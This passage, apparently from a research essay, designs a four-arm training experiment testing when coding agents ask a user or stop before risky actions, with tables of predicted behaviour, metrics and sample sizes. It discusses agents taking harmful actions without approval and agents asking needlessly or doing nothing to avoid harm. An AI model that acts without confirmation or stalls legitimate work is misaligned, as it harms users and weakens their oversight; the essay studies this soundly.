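Training can help most when the agent has to recognize that it is guessing, or that a routine-looking action could do serious damage. For everything else, the default assumption should be that a good prompt and sensible harness rules are enough, unless there is evidence that training adds something. Any test of varied settings should therefore include an agent without this training but with such a prompt and rules. Otherwise, researchers may credit training with gains that a paragraph of instructions could have produced.

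### An experiment with four arms

A decisive test would start with four copies of one model and give them the same tasks, the same number of attempts and the same charge for harm. Only the supervision during training would differ:

- **No user.** Nobody ever answers.
- **User always present.** Replies come within a minute.
- **Varied and hidden.** Half the episodes have a user, and the agent doesn't know which.
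- **Varied and visible.** The same episodes, with the setting stated in the instructions.

Some tasks should be complete and others should lack a detail, so that the agent has to tell them apart. The harm should vary as well. The next table uses the numbers from the earlier example to show when each copy should ask or stop, assuming that the copy learns exactly what the reward favours and behaves the same way in the test.

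| Training | *H* = 1 | *H* = 8 | *H* = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No user | Never | Never | Always |
| User always present | Always | Always | Always |
| Varied and hidden | Never | Always | Always |
| Varied and visible | Only if a user is present | Only if a user is present | Always |

An experiment with only minor harms would show no effect of hidden variation, because at *H* = 1 an agent trained with it behaves like one trained alone. An experiment with only catastrophic harms would show no difference among the four agents. To distinguish the agents, an experiment needs to include harms of intermediate severity.

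The test should also include a setting that none of the agents has met, such as a user who replies after an hour, with a penalty of 0.2. Here an agent should go ahead at *H* = 1 and ask at *H* = 8. An agent that had only learned to ask whenever its instructions mention a user would wrongly ask at *H* = 1.

Three measures would capture most of what matters:

| Measure | Calculation |
| --- | --- |
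| Warranted questions | Times the agent asked or stopped ÷ decisions where doing so was worth the cost |
| Needless questions | Times the agent asked or stopped ÷ decisions where it wasn't worth the cost |
| Unconfirmed harmful actions | Wrong actions taken without approval ÷ opportunities to take one |

The researchers would also have to report completed tasks, because an agent that does nothing takes no harmful actions. They should plant opportunities for harm in the test, since waiting for a mistake that happens 5% of the time to occur naturally would take far too long. They would need about 430 opportunities per arm to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% rate of unconfirmed harmful actions from a 5% rate.

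Each arm would also need several training runs. Three of Bao and colleagues' runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 points, and variation that large could hide a real effect or be mistaken for one.

If varied, visible training performed best on the unfamiliar setting, that would strongly support the design. If the agent with a constant user did just as well, the improvement would come from having someone to ask and a score that counts harm, and the extra settings would be wasted effort. A fifth copy could use the control from Terven and colleagues, with the settings stated in the prompt but a fixed penalty for asking in the reward. This would show whether the agent had learned from the reward to use the settings or could already follow them.

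A small version of this experiment wouldn't need a large company's resources. Terven and colleagues did all twelve of their RL runs, with a 14-billion-parameter model, on a machine with a single NVIDIA GB10 chip. Coding episodes are far longer than trivia questions, so this experiment would take much more computation, but its tasks could be as short as the leap-day fix.
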